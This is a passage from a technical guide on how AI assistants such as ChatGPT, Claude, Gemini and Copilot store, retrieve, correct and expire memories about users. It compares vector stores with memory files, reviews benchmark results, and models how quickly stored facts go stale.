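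Zep's documentation still describes this arrangement. *Beyond Dialogue Time* (2026) objects that Zep ignores time during retrieval, so an expired fact can still rank highly. This does limited harm if the model reads the end date, but a missing end date is worse. Zep prints "present" as the end of any fact that nothing has contradicted. If a user moves away from Seattle and never mentions it, the model will read that she has lived there from some past date until the present, which is more misleading than an undated note. Zep's *Context Graph overview* warns that a link to the source does not guarantee that the fact is correct.

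### Claude's search of past chats

Mem0 and Zep normally search before the model receives the message, and the user sees only the answer. Claude instead searches past chats by making a tool call itself, which the user can see. As of autumn 2026, Anthropic offers this search on paid plans. It uses retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), the general term for fetching text and giving it to a model before it answers, and the reply includes citations linking to the original conversations.

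Those links make a stale answer easier to catch. If a user asks about her kitchen and gets the measurements of the one in her old flat, she can open the cited chat, see that it predates her move, and delete it. However, any memory entry Claude made from that chat will remain.

Claude can seem to have forgotten a past conversation when its search can't reach it. Inside a project, Claude searches only that project's conversations, and outside projects, it searches only chats that don't belong to any project. The search never finds incognito chats, and it doesn't work for organisations that manage their own encryption keys. Users can also switch it off without turning off the rest of Claude's memory.

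### Files and vector stores compared

A vector store usually takes up less of the context window than a memory file. Ten one-sentence entries come to perhaps 200 tokens, compared with about 6,000 for a full MEMORY.md. But extracting the facts requires a model call, which costs money, and the saving in tokens shrinks as *k* grows. Mem0 used nearly 7,000 tokens per question in its 2026 tests. Graphs can also become large. Chhikara and colleagues reported that Zep's graph took more than 600,000 tokens per conversation, when the conversations averaged 26,000, though this is one vendor's measurement of a competitor.

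**Inspectability.** Anyone can open a text file and read it. A developer can also list the sentences in a vector store, but people can't interpret the embeddings, and the sentences alone don't explain why one ranked above another. Mem0's search results show a single combined score but not the recency factor. To investigate a wrong answer, a developer needs a log of what each search returned, and Zep tells developers that the application must keep one.

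A vector search can miss an entry because ten others scored higher or because its score fell below a threshold, whereas a file that loads in full can't miss anything within its size limit. Keyword matching may not recover the missed entry. According to Mem0, keywords in its open-source version only reorder entries already found by similarity, so an entry containing a rare product code could match the query exactly and still never appear. Depending on the database, keyword matching may also be off until the developer installs an extra package.

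**Ease of correction.** In a file, someone can find "Seattle" with a text search and change the line. In a vector store, the application has to find the entry's identifier, replace the text and compute a new embedding. It also has to find any other entries that imply the old address, such as one about a favourite café in Seattle. *Control-Plane Placement Shapes Forgetting* (2026) found that Graphiti, the graph library behind Zep, could remove an episode by its identifier but could not delete in bulk whatever matched a query.

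For a single user's preferences and standing instructions, a short file is better on three of these four points and is inexpensive. A vector store becomes worthwhile when the history is too long to load, or an application has many users and nobody will maintain a file for each.

### Which finds the right answer more often?

The many scores vendors have published are hard to compare. Chhikara and colleagues tested Mem0 on LoCoMo, a set of questions about ten long conversations. Mem0 got 66.9% right, compared with 61.0% for the best version of a plain search over the chats and 72.9% for a model given the whole conversation. Mem0 was much faster than that model, returning 95% of its answers within 1.4 seconds instead of 17. Letta, another vendor, reported 74% on the same test for an agent that used ordinary file operations (*Benchmarking AI Agent Memory*, 2025).

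On LongMemEval, where the histories average about 115,000 tokens, Rasmussen and colleagues reported 71.2% for GPT-4o with Zep and 60.2% for GPT-4o given the full history. Zep did worse than the full history on one type of question, about what the assistant had said. Mem0 reported 94.4% in 2026 for its hosted platform, with up to 200 entries retrieved per question. Developers who keep the default of 10 entries or use the open-source version may not get the same result.

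The most useful independent comparison is by He, Zhoubian and colleagues (2026), in *Memory Tax*. They tested 11 memory systems, though not Mem0 or Zep, against a plain vector search over pieces of the original chats. These are the percentages of correct answers with GPT-5.6 Luna at its low reasoning setting, on samples of each test:

| What the model received | LongMemEval-s | PersonaMem-v2 | MINT-Eval |
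|---|---|---|---|
| No history | 17.6 | 28.5 | 8.5 |
| The whole history | 84.0 | 43.6 | 39.7 |
| Results of two rounds of plain search | 90.0 | 48.4 | 34.5 |
| Results from the best of the 11 memory systems | 84.0 | 45.9 | 38.4 |
| Results from OpenViking, which arranges memory as a tree of files | 63.0 | 38.2 | 24.2 |

Plain search beat every memory system on the first two tests, but two systems beat it on MINT-Eval, whose questions more often require combining several facts. With the smaller models Qwen3.5-4B and Qwen3.6-27B, plain search also came first on LongMemEval-s, but a few memory systems slightly outscored it on the other tests.

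He et al. traced the losses to two causes. Some systems discarded information when they extracted facts; PlugMem, for instance, kept only 79.6% of a sample of facts intact. Others kept the information but made it harder to find by splitting it among several entries, mixing it with unrelated material or rewording it so that it no longer resembled the question. OpenViking's poor score is weak evidence about how well a hand-written CLAUDE.md works, because that file is short and loads in full.

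Keyword search over the original text can also do well. *Is Grep All You Need?* (2026) gave agents either vector search or grep, a command that finds lines containing a given string. On 116 LongMemEval questions, grep gave better answers in every pairing of model and agent program, including Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI, when the results went straight into the conversation. Keywords alone did worse than keywords and embeddings together in tests by He and colleagues, possibly because their keyword method was very simple, while an agent with grep can try another word when the first one fails. LongMemEval's questions also concern specific personal facts and dates, which suit exact matching. Grep would have more trouble with a question about someone's "hometown" if the chats mentioned "Austin" but never used the word "hometown".

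Most of these results support keeping the original conversations, even if the application also extracts facts from them. *Forget Freely, Grep Later* (2026) describes a system that logs every message and tool result as plain text and gives the agent a grep tool to search the log. Existing systems can also add the original conversations as a second source. When He and colleagues had SimpleMem search them alongside its own entries, its LongMemEval-s score with Qwen3.6-27B rose from 73.6% to 82.8%, slightly above plain search.

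## Keeping a user profile that is rewritten in the background

A search of old chats returns what the user wrote at the time. If she wrote "I'm going to Singapore in July" in May, a search in September finds a sentence about a future trip, and the model has to check the date and work out that the trip has probably happened while it answers. Some consumer assistants do this work beforehand. Outside any conversation, a model rereads past chats, decides what seems to be true now, and writes a profile that the application uses in new chats. This is generally called background synthesis, and OpenAI calls its version "dreaming".

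### Why lists of saved facts fell short

When OpenAI redesigned ChatGPT's memory in June 2026, it acknowledged two weaknesses in saved memories, the list of notes it had launched in 2024. The model wrote entries only during a conversation and relied on strong cues, such as "remember I'm traveling to Singapore in July". If a user only mentioned the trip while asking about luggage, the model might not save it. The entries also tended to become wrong or irrelevant over time.

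In the chat histories that Dash and colleagues examined, only 4% of the entries saved by ChatGPT's original memory feature followed a user's request. This contradicts The Decoder's *ChatGPT now saves narrative dossiers about you*, which describes the feature as saving only what users explicitly told it to save. Little prompted the model to revisit its entries, because people tell an assistant about a trip they are planning but seldom mention afterwards that it is over. A process that runs between conversations can compare an entry with the current date without waiting for a message.

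ChatGPT's use of past chats, added in April 2025, relied on the first version of dreaming. OpenAI says that it partly made up for the saved list going out of date but was never good enough to replace the list.

### ChatGPT's system of June 2026

The new version doesn't use the list. OpenAI announced it on 4 June 2026, the same day as the report *ChatGPT's memory is getting better, especially if you're on the free tier* (Bonifacic, 2026). A background process combines information from many conversations into a prose profile that the user sees, with sections on subjects such as work, hobbies and travel.

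Once a trip is over, the process can change "You're going to Singapore in July" to "You went to Singapore in July 2026". The user doesn't have to do anything, because the process only needs the planned date and today's date to make the change. The new sentence also includes the year, so it will still make sense in 2028.

However, the dates alone don't show that the trip took place. If the user cancelled it and never told ChatGPT, the rewrite replaced an accurate record of a plan with a false statement. "You planned to visit Singapore in July 2026" would be safer and still stop the assistant from recommending restaurants there.

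The background process also can't infer from the date alone that a user has left Leeds. It needs evidence from later chats, such as questions about schools in another city, and then has to determine whether she has moved or is asking for a friend.

Besides past chats, ChatGPT can look for such evidence in files, connected apps such as Gmail, and custom instructions (guidance the user has typed into the settings), according to OpenAI's help page of October 2026. A new lease in an email might reveal a move that the user never mentioned. But these extra sources can contain an old address too. ChatGPT may also use remembered details to word a web search, so if the remembered city is out of date, it could find current, accurate pages about restaurants in the wrong place.

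### OpenAI's test results

OpenAI compared three generations of memory for its Plus and Pro subscribers: saved memories alone, saved memories with the first version of dreaming, and the new system. It tested each on three abilities.

For factual recall, the model had to answer prompts that depended on a fact about the user. In OpenAI's example, someone asks what to buy to use automatic flash metering with "my underwater photography setup", and a good answer takes into account the equipment mentioned in earlier chats. For preferences, a vegetarian might ask for meal ideas without repeating that she is vegetarian. For staying current, OpenAI used prompts whose correct answer changes over time, like the request for takeaway after a trip to Singapore.

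The Decoder and Arora (2026), in *ChatGPT can now remember better*, reported these scores, in per cent:

| Ability | 2024: saved memories | 2025: saved memories and first dreaming | 2026: new dreaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recalling facts | 41.5 | 67.9 | 82.8 |
| Following preferences | 31.4 | 55.3 | 71.3 |
| Staying current | – | 52.2 | 75.1 |

Neither outlet gives a 2024 score for staying current. In the last year that score rose more than the other two, as the failure rate fell from 47.8% to 24.9%. The new system still failed about a quarter of the cases in a test of the problem OpenAI designed it to fix. It did slightly worse on preferences, failing 28.7%. OpenAI chose prompts in which time mattered, and many everyday questions don't depend on time, so the result doesn't mean that a quarter of ChatGPT's ordinary answers are out of date.

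OpenAI describes the kinds of prompt it used, but not how many there were or who graded the answers. It also doesn't say whether the same language model answered in all three conditions. If the 2026 system had a newer model as well as a newer memory, some of the improvement may have come from the model.

The scores also combine failures that affect users very differently. If the profile is stale, ChatGPT might recommend a restaurant in Singapore to a user who is now on another continent. If the profile has lost the user's home town, or the model ignores a correct profile, the answer might just be generic. A developer would fix each of these three problems in a different place.

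It is also unclear how often ChatGPT uses memory when it shouldn't. OpenAI counts instructions such as "don't bring up Stan again" as preferences, but its other examples all reward the model for using stored information, so a system that mentioned wildlife photography in every answer might lose few points on tests like these. The scores also don't cover free users, who get a version that takes about a fifth of the computing power it previously needed.

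### What ChatGPT users can see

ChatGPT's settings include a memory summary, where a user can read the main points of her profile. She can type a correction, highlight a passage to correct, add new information, or say which topics ChatGPT should bring up and when.

OpenAI says the summary may omit details that are less relevant, that don't suit a summary, or that come from sources ChatGPT doesn't display individually. In the photography example, ChatGPT's answer names the user's camera, its underwater housing and two models of flash. A summary might mention only an interest in underwater photography, and ChatGPT could still use the equipment details. Similarly, if a user doesn't find her old address in the summary, ChatGPT may still be using it.

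She can get more detail from Sources, a list that may appear below an answer when ChatGPT has used personal context. It can show the past chat, saved memory, file or email that contributed, and she may be able to open the item or mark it as not relevant. The list can include details missing from the summary, but only after ChatGPT has used them, and OpenAI warns that it may not show every factor behind a response.

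The summary also offers an option called "Don't mention this again", which reduces future references to the information but does not delete the original source. If ChatGPT has the wrong address, correcting it is more useful, because hiding the old address doesn't supply the new one. To remove a fact completely, the user has to delete it from the summary and everywhere else it appears, including saved memories, chats, files and connected apps.

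Some users can switch back to the old list of saved memories. They then get separate entries that they can read and delete one by one, but they lose the process that updates them.

### Claude's move to separate topics

Anthropic moved away from background rewriting in 2026, when topics written during the chat replaced the summary that Claude rebuilt every 24 hours. According to Anthropic's help page, the summary remains available only on Enterprise plans.

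Topics remove the delay that came with the daily summary. Under that system, a user who mentioned a change in the morning could still get an outdated answer at lunchtime, unless she had explicitly told Claude to remember it.

Claude no longer rebuilds everything on a schedule, and Anthropic describes no process that revisits a topic just because time has passed. If a user goes to Singapore and never mentions the trip again, the topic may still describe it as upcoming. The older system could fix such a sentence during its daily rebuild, although Anthropic doesn't say how reliably it did.

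Users can inspect Claude's topics more fully than ChatGPT's profile. Anthropic says the settings page shows everything Claude remembers, and the user can open, edit or delete each topic. A fact that appears in no topic may still turn up when Claude searches old chats. Each project also has its own memory, so someone who corrects her job title in the general topics should probably check her projects too.

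By default, topics exclude sensitive subjects such as health, religion and politics. A user who wants Claude to remember her peanut allergy would probably need to change that setting first. Claude then shows a notice each time it saves something sensitive, so she can check the wording right away. It never saves some kinds of information, including immigration status and criminal history, even if she asks.

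Moving memory to a new format can also lose facts. Anthropic let users export their old memory until 9 September 2026. It advised anyone who thought Claude had forgotten something to paste the export into a chat and point out what was missing.

### Gemini and Copilot

Google's Gemini keeps explicit instructions separate from what it infers. It keeps the instructions a user asks it to save until she deletes them. A feature called Memory uses her past chats to generate what Google (2026) calls "personalised insights". The setting was on by default when it launched in Britain in April 2026, according to Google's *Gemini launches new personalisation features in the UK*.

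Until autumn 2026, users had little control over those insights. The August version of Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* (2026) told them to delete a past chat if Gemini used an unwanted detail from it. The 26 October version introduces a Memory summary, where users can add, correct or delete details. Tom's Guide's *Google Gemini now lets you see everything it remembers about you* describes the summary as bullet points about the user's background, relationships, work, interests and preferences.

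Users can also tell Gemini in plain language to remove details such as an old phone number, and a Memory history view shows past changes, according to The Free Press Journal's *Gemini Gets 'Memory Summary' Page*. A history is particularly useful when a model maintains the profile, because without one, a user who finds a wrong fact can't tell whether it was always wrong or whether the model recently replaced a correct one.

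Officially, the Memory summary is for adults in the US who pay for a Google AI plan. Keverenge (2026) reported on 10 November in *Google rolls out Gemini Memory summary to let you see and edit* that it also worked on a free account outside the US, in desktop and mobile browsers but not in the Gemini mobile app.

Corrections take more work if the user has connected apps such as Gmail or Google Photos. To make Gemini forget a fact from one of these apps, Google tells her to delete every chat that contains it and disconnect the app. If she does only one, Gemini may find the fact again through the other. If she instead changes or deletes the original email, Gemini may take days to reflect the change. She can also regenerate an answer without personalisation and compare the two versions. The comparison may be more informative than Gemini's label for answers that use saved information, since Google's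 *Save info and reference past chats in Gemini Apps* warns that the label is sometimes wrong.

Microsoft's Copilot handles memory differently for personal and work accounts. In the consumer app released on 18 August 2026, users can see a list of saved memories and delete them individually or all at once. In the previous app, they saw what Copilot remembered by asking, "What do you know about me?" Switching memory off in the old app made Copilot forget its memories of the user's conversations, according to Microsoft's earlier instructions. In the new app, saved entries remain until the user deletes them, so someone who switches memory off and later turns it on again could bring back entries that are months out of date.

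For users with a Microsoft 365 account, Copilot displays "Memory updated" when it saves something they asked it to remember. Microsoft says Copilot also merges related entries and updates outdated details, so a saved memory may not keep its original wording. Copilot also infers details from chat history, and may revise or discard them depending on which prove most useful. Administrators can search for and delete both saved and inferred memories. Microsoft's audit log doesn't record memory actions, so an employer investigating a bad answer could find the current entry but couldn't use the log to see when it changed.

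### Choosing when to write and in what form

Anyone designing a memory has to decide when the model writes to it and whether it holds separate entries or continuous prose. OpenAI's results don't settle either question, because its redesign changed the writing process and the format together. The timing matters most in cases like these:

| What happens | Memory written during the chat | Memory rewritten periodically |
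|---|---|---|
| The user says she has moved | The next chat can use the new city | New chats may use the old city until the process runs |
| A trip ends and nobody mentions it | The entry stays as it was | The process can update it from the date |
| The user says she is moving, then changes her mind later in the chat | The model may save the move too early | The process can read the whole chat first |
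| The user corrects a wrong fact | The correction is available in the next chat | A later rewrite may restore the old fact from an old chat |

The last case can be especially frustrating, because the user has already followed the product's instructions. A developer can reduce the risk by saving each correction as a dated entry and instructing the background process to prioritize it over older chats.

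A profile's format affects how much a correction changes. Suppose a prose profile reads, "She lives in Seattle, where she works at a hospital and takes her daughter swimming on Saturdays." If the user replaces "Seattle" with "Portland", the profile also moves her job and the swimming to Portland, which may be wrong. If the three facts are separate entries, she can change the city without affecting the others, but an entry about the hospital in Seattle may then be out of date. A model that rewrites the whole profile can consider all three facts together, though it may have to guess whether she changed jobs.

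Separate entries are also easier to check. Each can have its own date, a link to the chat it came from and a delete button. A sentence in a prose profile may combine facts from several years, so a single date would be misleading. But most people would find a page of prose easier to read than several hundred short entries, and might be more likely to notice a mistake in it.

Periodic rewriting also takes more computing power, since a model has to process each user's history even if nothing has changed. OpenAI says it had to cut the computing power needed by a factor of about five before it could offer free users a version that met its standards.

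For most applications, combining immediate saves with background processing seems best. The assistant can save changes immediately as separate, dated entries, and a scheduled process can look for expired dates and contradictions. The application can generate a readable summary from those entries and keep a history of every change the process made. Each new summary should start from the entries or the original chats, never from the previous summary, because repeated rewriting can introduce errors.

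## Deciding how long an entry lasts

A background process can correct an entry only if it can use a date or a later chat. Without either, the entry stays until someone replaces or deletes it or a time limit expires. Google's Memory Bank sets no time limit by default, while GitHub Copilot deletes entries that go unused for 28 days.

### What replaces an entry

In a vector store, a new entry normally replaces an old one only if the application writes it under the same identifier. Developers call this kind of write an upsert, because it updates the record if the identifier exists and inserts one if it doesn't. According to Pinecone's *Upsert records*, an upsert to an existing identifier overwrites the whole record. Qdrant, another vector database, also overwrites by default.

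Suppose an application has saved "The user lives in Seattle" as `fact-0412`, and the user moves to Portland. Writing the new city to `fact-0412` replaces Seattle, but writing it to a new entry, `fact-0977`, leaves both cities in the store, and a search for the user's home can return either. The database can't detect that the two entries conflict. An application that generates a new identifier for every fact therefore never overwrites an old one, even when the user clearly says they have moved.

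One remedy is to name the identifier after the subject, such as `user-83/home-city`, so that each new home city overwrites the last. This suits facts that have one value at a time. It would be dangerous for `user-83/allergy`, where a second allergy would erase the first.

Overwriting a whole record also erases any metadata the application doesn't send again, such as the date and the link to the source chat. Pinecone has a separate operation for changing part of a record, but if a developer changes only the text, the old embedding remains and searches will still match the entry as if it were about Seattle.

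When memory is stored in files, a model that misquotes the line it wants to replace changes nothing, but the `create` command in Anthropic's memory tool can delete too much. Anthropic tells the model that `create` "creates or overwrites" a file. If the developer allows overwriting, a model that uses `create` to save one new sentence to an existing `/memories/travel.md` erases every other line in it.

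Some services use a model to match entries by meaning. Google Cloud's *Set up Memory Bank* describes a similarity search that finds existing entries related to the new information. A model then adds, updates or deletes entries. This resembles Mem0's 2025 design and likewise depends on the search finding the old entry. By default, the model receives only the current version of each related entry. Developers can include earlier versions so that a passing remark doesn't displace a long-standing pattern. This uses more tokens and might also delay updates when something has really changed. For example, if a user moves from Seattle to Portland, a single mention of Portland could look like an outlier next to ten versions that list Seattle.

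According to AWS's *Building smarter AI agents*, Amazon's AgentCore marks the older of two conflicting entries inactive, but if the merging step fails, AgentCore just adds the new entry.

Asking an assistant to forget something may not delete it. In the code editor VS Code, asking to forget one of Copilot's cloud memories only downvotes it, according to Microsoft's *Use memory with agents in VS Code*. To remove it permanently, the user has to open the settings on GitHub.

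### Retention rules by product

These are the default rules. The documentation for Files.com and AgentCore has no date, so anyone relying on those two should check them again.

| System | What removes an entry | If the source disappears | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code's notes | The user or the model edits or deletes it | The notes stay when old transcripts go | November 2026 |
| Claude's topics | The user deletes it or asks Claude to forget it | The topic stays | August 2026 |
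| Claude's older summary, now only on Enterprise plans | The daily rebuild drops it, or the user edits it out | Material from deleted chats goes within 24 hours | August 2026 |
| ChatGPT's saved memories | The user deletes it or asks ChatGPT to forget it | The memory stays | October 2026 |
| Files.com's assistant | 12 months pass without the user restating it | Not stated | Undated |
| GitHub Copilot | 28 days pass without use | A fact about code fails its check if the code no longer supports it | November 2026 |
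| Google's Memory Bank | Nothing, unless the developer sets a time-to-live | Not stated | November 2026 |
| AgentCore's long-term records | Nothing, unless the developer deletes it | The record stays when the raw conversation expires | Undated |

Copilot's expiry rule changed during 2026. When the feature entered public preview in January, GitHub (2026) said that memories expired automatically after 28 days, without mentioning whether use affected this. GitHub now says that the limit applies to unused entries, and that the timer may restart whenever Copilot successfully checks an entry and uses it. Some entries could therefore now last for years.

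AgentCore deletes the raw events of a conversation after a set period, but the records a model extracts from them have no automatic expiry. The developer must set this period to between 1 and 365 days, according to AWS's *Memory* reference. AWS's *Memory L2 construct*, a component for setting up the service in code, defaults to 90 days.

Developers who build on a vector database can often set how long entries last. Weaviate's *Time to live (TTL)* describes a feature, added in version 1.36, that measures an entry's lifetime from its creation, its last update or a date stored in the entry. Weaviate deletes expired entries only if the developer has also scheduled the deletion process. Until that process runs, expired entries can still appear in search results unless the developer has chosen to filter them out.

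Zilliz, which offers the Milvus database as a managed service, stops returning entries as soon as they expire and typically removes them from storage within 24 hours. According to Zilliz's *Set Collection TTL*, a collection can have either one lifetime for all its entries or a separate expiry date for each, but not both. An entry with an empty date never expires. Separate expiry dates are still in preview.

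If the database has no expiry feature, the developer can store a date with each entry and regularly run a job that deletes the old ones.

### Deleting the chat or switching memory off

Deleting a chat may not remove a fact from the assistant's memory, because ChatGPT's saved memories and Claude's topics remain after the user deletes the source chats. Claude's older summary did not keep facts from deleted chats.

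Both designs are reasonable. Someone tidying her chat history probably doesn't want the assistant to forget that she is a vegetarian. But someone who deletes a conversation about a job she has decided not to take probably does want the job forgotten, and she may not think to look for a separate entry. Keeping the entry without the chat also makes a mistake in it harder to trace, because nobody can reread what the user said.

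The change matters more to organisations. Anthropic says that when a company sets its chats to expire after a fixed period, the topics derived from them remain. But it also says that memory follows the organisation's existing chat retention policies. These statements are hard to reconcile, so a company with legal duties to delete data should ask Anthropic which applies. Account owners can't view or edit an employee's topics. They can switch memory off for the whole organisation, but this immediately and permanently deletes everyone's topics.

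Deleting the entry but not the chat can also leave the information available, because ChatGPT can draw on old conversations. Even when a user deletes both, OpenAI may keep a log of the saved memory for up to 30 days for safety and debugging. Memory Bank keeps earlier versions of its entries for 365 days by default. The assistant no longer uses these logs and earlier versions in its answers, but a company that has promised to erase a customer's data needs to know they exist.

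Switching off an assistant's memory usually doesn't delete everything stored there. Claude users can either pause memory, which keeps the entries, or reset it, which deletes them. Files.com keeps existing entries when a user switches memory off. If a code repository's administrator switches off Copilot's memory there, Copilot stops reading and storing facts about that repository but keeps the ones it has, according to GitHub's *Copilot memory has more controls for deletion scope and the Copilot CLI* (2026). Those facts would presumably expire after 28 days without use.

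Products also differ when the user switches memory back on. Claude and Files.com don't create memories from chats that took place while it was off. ChatGPT may create new memories from any chats still in the user's history.

### Counting from writing, use or confirmation

A time limit needs a starting point, and the choice can matter more than the number of days. Suppose an assistant saves "The user lives in Leeds" on 1 January. The user mentions Leeds again on 1 March and moves away on 1 June without saying so. The assistant uses the entry every week. With a limit of 180 days, the three usual starting points give very different results:

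| The limit counts from | The entry goes on | Time in use after the move |
|---|---|---|
| Writing | 30 June | 29 days |
| The user's last confirmation | 28 August | 88 days |
| Last use | No date, while weekly use continues | No limit |

Counting an entry's lifetime from when it was written works best here, but only because the user moved. If she had stayed in Leeds, this method would have deleted a correct address four months after she last confirmed it.

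Counting an entry's lifetime from its last use clears out entries that nobody needs. But an outdated address can stay in memory as long as the assistant keeps using it, because use is evidence that an entry is relevant, not that it is true. Copilot's 28-day limit would also delete a note about a peanut allergy if the assistant had no reason to use it for a month. In a code project, the same limit could remove the steps for an annual release eleven months before anyone needed them.

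The problem is worst for entries that load at the start of every conversation. If the application counts loading as use, their timer restarts every time and they never expire. A scoring formula in AWS's *Designing lifecycle policies for AgentCore memory* makes this easy to check. With the default settings, each entry scores

*score = 0.4e^(−0.0268c) + 0.35e^(−0.0268a) + 0.25 × min(n/50, 1)*

where *c* is the number of days since the entry's creation, *a* the number of days since anyone last read it and *n* the number of times anyone has read it. A score below 0.3 marks the entry for merging or deletion. If the assistant reads the entry daily, *a* is never more than 1, so the middle term alone is at least 0.34. After 50 readings, the last term adds a permanent 0.25. Once an entry like this is over a year old, it would take about 73 days without a single reading to fall below the threshold.

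AWS's example workflow combines the score with an age limit. Each night, it deletes everything more than 90 days old and then scores what is left. A model merges the low-scoring entries, and the workflow saves the result as a new record and deletes the originals. The new record has a new creation date, which gives the old facts another 90 days. With the default settings, an entry that the assistant uses every day is therefore deleted after 90 days, while the facts in one that nobody has read for about five weeks may be merged into a new record and last longer. A developer could prevent this by giving the merged record the creation date of its oldest source.

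Anthropic's guidance for its memory tool recommends periodically deleting files that the model hasn't accessed for a long time. Since the model lists the directory before every task, the developer should count a file as accessed only when the model opens it. Even then, a file of general guidelines that the model opens for every task will never qualify for deletion. Maintenance jobs that read entries can also make them look recently accessed, unless the developer excludes those reads.

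Copilot checks facts about code before using them, which reduces the problem. *Building an agentic memory system for GitHub Copilot* (GitHub, 2026) gives the example of a memory that the API version must match in three places, stored with the file and line number of each. When the fact becomes relevant, Copilot looks at those lines in the current branch, the version of the code it is working on, and uses the fact only if they still support it. Restarting the timer then makes sense, because Copilot has just checked the fact against the current code.

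Copilot can't check a user's preferences against code, so it uses its "best judgment" to decide whether they still apply. GitHub stores them with citations that may include the user's own words, but an old quotation doesn't show whether the user still wants the same thing. Copilot recalls relevant preferences when a session starts, so the expiry timer on an outdated one could keep restarting.

Counting from the last confirmation avoids this, because the assistant can't renew an entry by using it. Files.com's *Memory* describes an assistant that deletes a memory if the user hasn't restated it for 12 months. If she mentions the fact later, the assistant can learn it again. But people rarely repeat things they think the assistant knows. A user whose assistant already avoids peanuts has no reason to bring up her allergy, so she confirms the memory less often when it works well. The application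 could ask her before deleting anything important.

Memory Bank's time-to-live falls between these approaches. By default, any update to an entry restarts the lifetime of everything in it. Suppose an entry reads "I live in Leeds and work as a nurse", and the model adds that the user now works nights. The fact about Leeds then gets a full new lifetime, although the user said nothing about where she lives. Developers can set separate lifetimes for new and updated entries, and if they leave the lifetime for updated entries empty, an update by the model doesn't change the expiry date. Storing one fact per entry would also prevent an update to one fact from extending the lifetime of another.

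### How much of a store is out of date

A shorter lifetime leaves fewer stale entries in the store, but it also deletes more entries that are still true. A simple model shows how large each effect is. Suppose that facts of a certain kind change at a constant rate *r*, so a fact is equally likely to change tomorrow whether it has been true for a week or for ten years. The chance that an entry is still true at age *t* is then e^(−rt), and the chance that it is stale is

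*P(stale) = 1 − e^(−rt)*

A half-life, the time after which half the entries are stale, is easier to think about than the rate at which entries go stale. The rate is 0.693 divided by the half-life. With a half-life of one year, three-quarters of the entries are stale after two years.

A store holds entries of different ages. If the application writes them at a steady pace and deletes each one at age *T*, their ages are spread evenly between 0 and *T*. The stale share of the store is the average of the formula over that range:

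*stale share = (1/T) × ∫₀ᵀ (1 − e^(−rt)) dt = 1 − (1 − e^(−rT)) / (rT)*

For a half-life and a lifetime of one year each, *rT* is 0.693 and e^(−rT) is 0.5. The stale share is 1 − 0.5/0.693, or about 28%. Other lifetimes give these results for the same half-life:

| Lifetime | Stale share of the store | Entries still true when deleted | Share of all still-true facts that remain in the store |
|---|---|---|---|
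| 28 days | 3% | 95% | 5% |
| 1 year | 28% | 50% | 50% |
| 3 years | 58% | 12.5% | 87.5% |

The last column gives the share of still-true facts the user has mentioned that remain in the store. This share is 1 − e^(−rT), assuming that she has used the assistant for many years and never repeats herself. With a 28-day lifetime, almost nothing in the store is wrong, but the assistant has forgotten 95% of the facts that are still true.

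The same formula applies to a store with no expiry, where *T* is the time since the application began writing to it. With a one-year half-life, 28% of its entries would be stale after one year and 72% after five, if no one had corrected or deleted any.

The right lifetime depends on what mistakes cost. Let *b* be the benefit of having a true entry and *c* the harm from a stale one. On average, an entry is worth keeping as long as e^(−rt) × *b* is greater than (1 − e^(−rt)) × *c*, which gives a best lifetime of

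*T = ln(1 + b/c) / r*

If the benefit and the harm are equal, this is exactly one half-life. If a stale entry does three times as much harm as a true one does good, a fact with a one-year half-life should expire after about five months. If the benefit is ten times the harm, the same fact should last about three and a half years. Few developers could put exact numbers on *b* and *c*, but even a rough guess shows that a restaurant preference and a medical condition should have different limits.

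### Where the constant rate fails

Many facts don't change at a constant rate. An entry saying that a user is in Singapore for the week should be almost completely reliable on Wednesday and almost worthless the following Monday, because the trip has a near-certain end. An address can become less likely to change the longer someone lives there. Someone who has lived in a house for twenty years is probably less likely to move next month than someone on a six-month lease. The age of the entry doesn't distinguish them, because both may have told the assistant their address yesterday.

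The formula also gives misleading results when a store mixes different kinds of facts. Suppose half the entries are permanent, such as places of birth, and the other half have a half-life of 30 days. Among entries that reach six months, about half are stale and nearly all the rest are permanent. The proportion barely changes after that. An age limit of a year would delete about as many true entries as false ones, and the true ones would be the most worth keeping.

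Changes also tend to happen together. A user who moves may change her address, dentist, gym and route to work in the same week. This doesn't affect the average share of stale entries, but one user's entries may all be correct for years and then a dozen may become outdated at once.

The formula also assumes that nobody corrects entries and that the application writes them at a steady pace. But a new user may tell the assistant most of the important facts in the first month. Those entries then age together, so the store can become much staler than the formula predicts. The share of stale entries can also differ from the share of wrong answers, because recency weighting can keep old entries out of the results, while a single stale line that loads in every conversation can affect every answer.

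A developer can estimate the rate at which each kind of fact goes out of date by asking users to check a sample. If 80 out of 100 addresses saved six months ago are still right, the rate is −ln(0.8)/0.5, or about 0.45 a year, which makes the half-life about 1.6 years. The sample should include users who have said nothing about moving, since nobody has had a reason to correct their entries.

### Different lifetimes for different facts

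AWS suggests keeping summaries of conversations for 30 to 60 days, and facts and preferences for 6 to 12 months. For procedures, such as which tool to call when a user asks about costs, it suggests considering no limit. In its scoring formula, the setting that controls how fast scores fall varies by type of assistant. It is 7 days for a live support bot, 45 for a general assistant and 180 for a legal adviser. AWS presents these numbers as starting points and gives a reason for each, but no measurements.

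AWS's advice on procedures is the most doubtful. The same article opens with two failures AWS has seen. In one, a support agent treated a billing dispute as active four months after the company had settled it. An expiry of 30 to 60 days might well have prevented this. In the other, an agent repeated outdated deployment advice because old instructions were still in its memory. Such instructions are a procedure, so without a time limit they would stay there indefinitely. AWS does tell developers to check procedures as they change, and for these entries the check matters far more than the limit.

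A workable policy would choose the trigger first and the number of days second:

| Kind of entry | Example | What should end it |
|---|---|---|
| A fact with a known end | In Singapore until 14 June | The end date |
| A circumstance that may change | Lives in Leeds | A period since the user last confirmed it, with a question before deletion |
| A permanent or safety-critical fact | Allergic to peanuts | Only the user |
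| A fact that the assistant can check | The command that runs the tests | A failed check against the source |
| A summary of one conversation | Discussed a refund in March | A fixed period after writing |

The software limits how closely a developer can follow such a policy. Zilliz suits it well because each entry can have its own expiry date, so the Singapore entry can have one and the allergy entry can have none. Weaviate sets one rule for each collection, so the developer could put trips in a collection where expiry is counted from a stored date and allergies in one with no limit. Memory Bank's automatic settings depend on how an entry was created or updated rather than on its subject, so the developer would have to set the expiry of individual entries by hand. In a plain text file, the simplest method is to write the end date into the sentence, where both the model and anyone cleaning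 up the file can see it.

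## Recognising when an assistant acts on outdated entries

Some stored entries will be out of date even when their lifetime is well chosen. Their effect is hard to see from the answers alone, because a list of dentists in the user's old city reads just as well as a correct one.

### Three ways to miss an update

Take again the user who has moved from Seattle to Portland and asks for a dentist near home. If the assistant recommends one in Seattle, any of three failures could be the cause:

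| Failure | What a developer would find |
|---|---|
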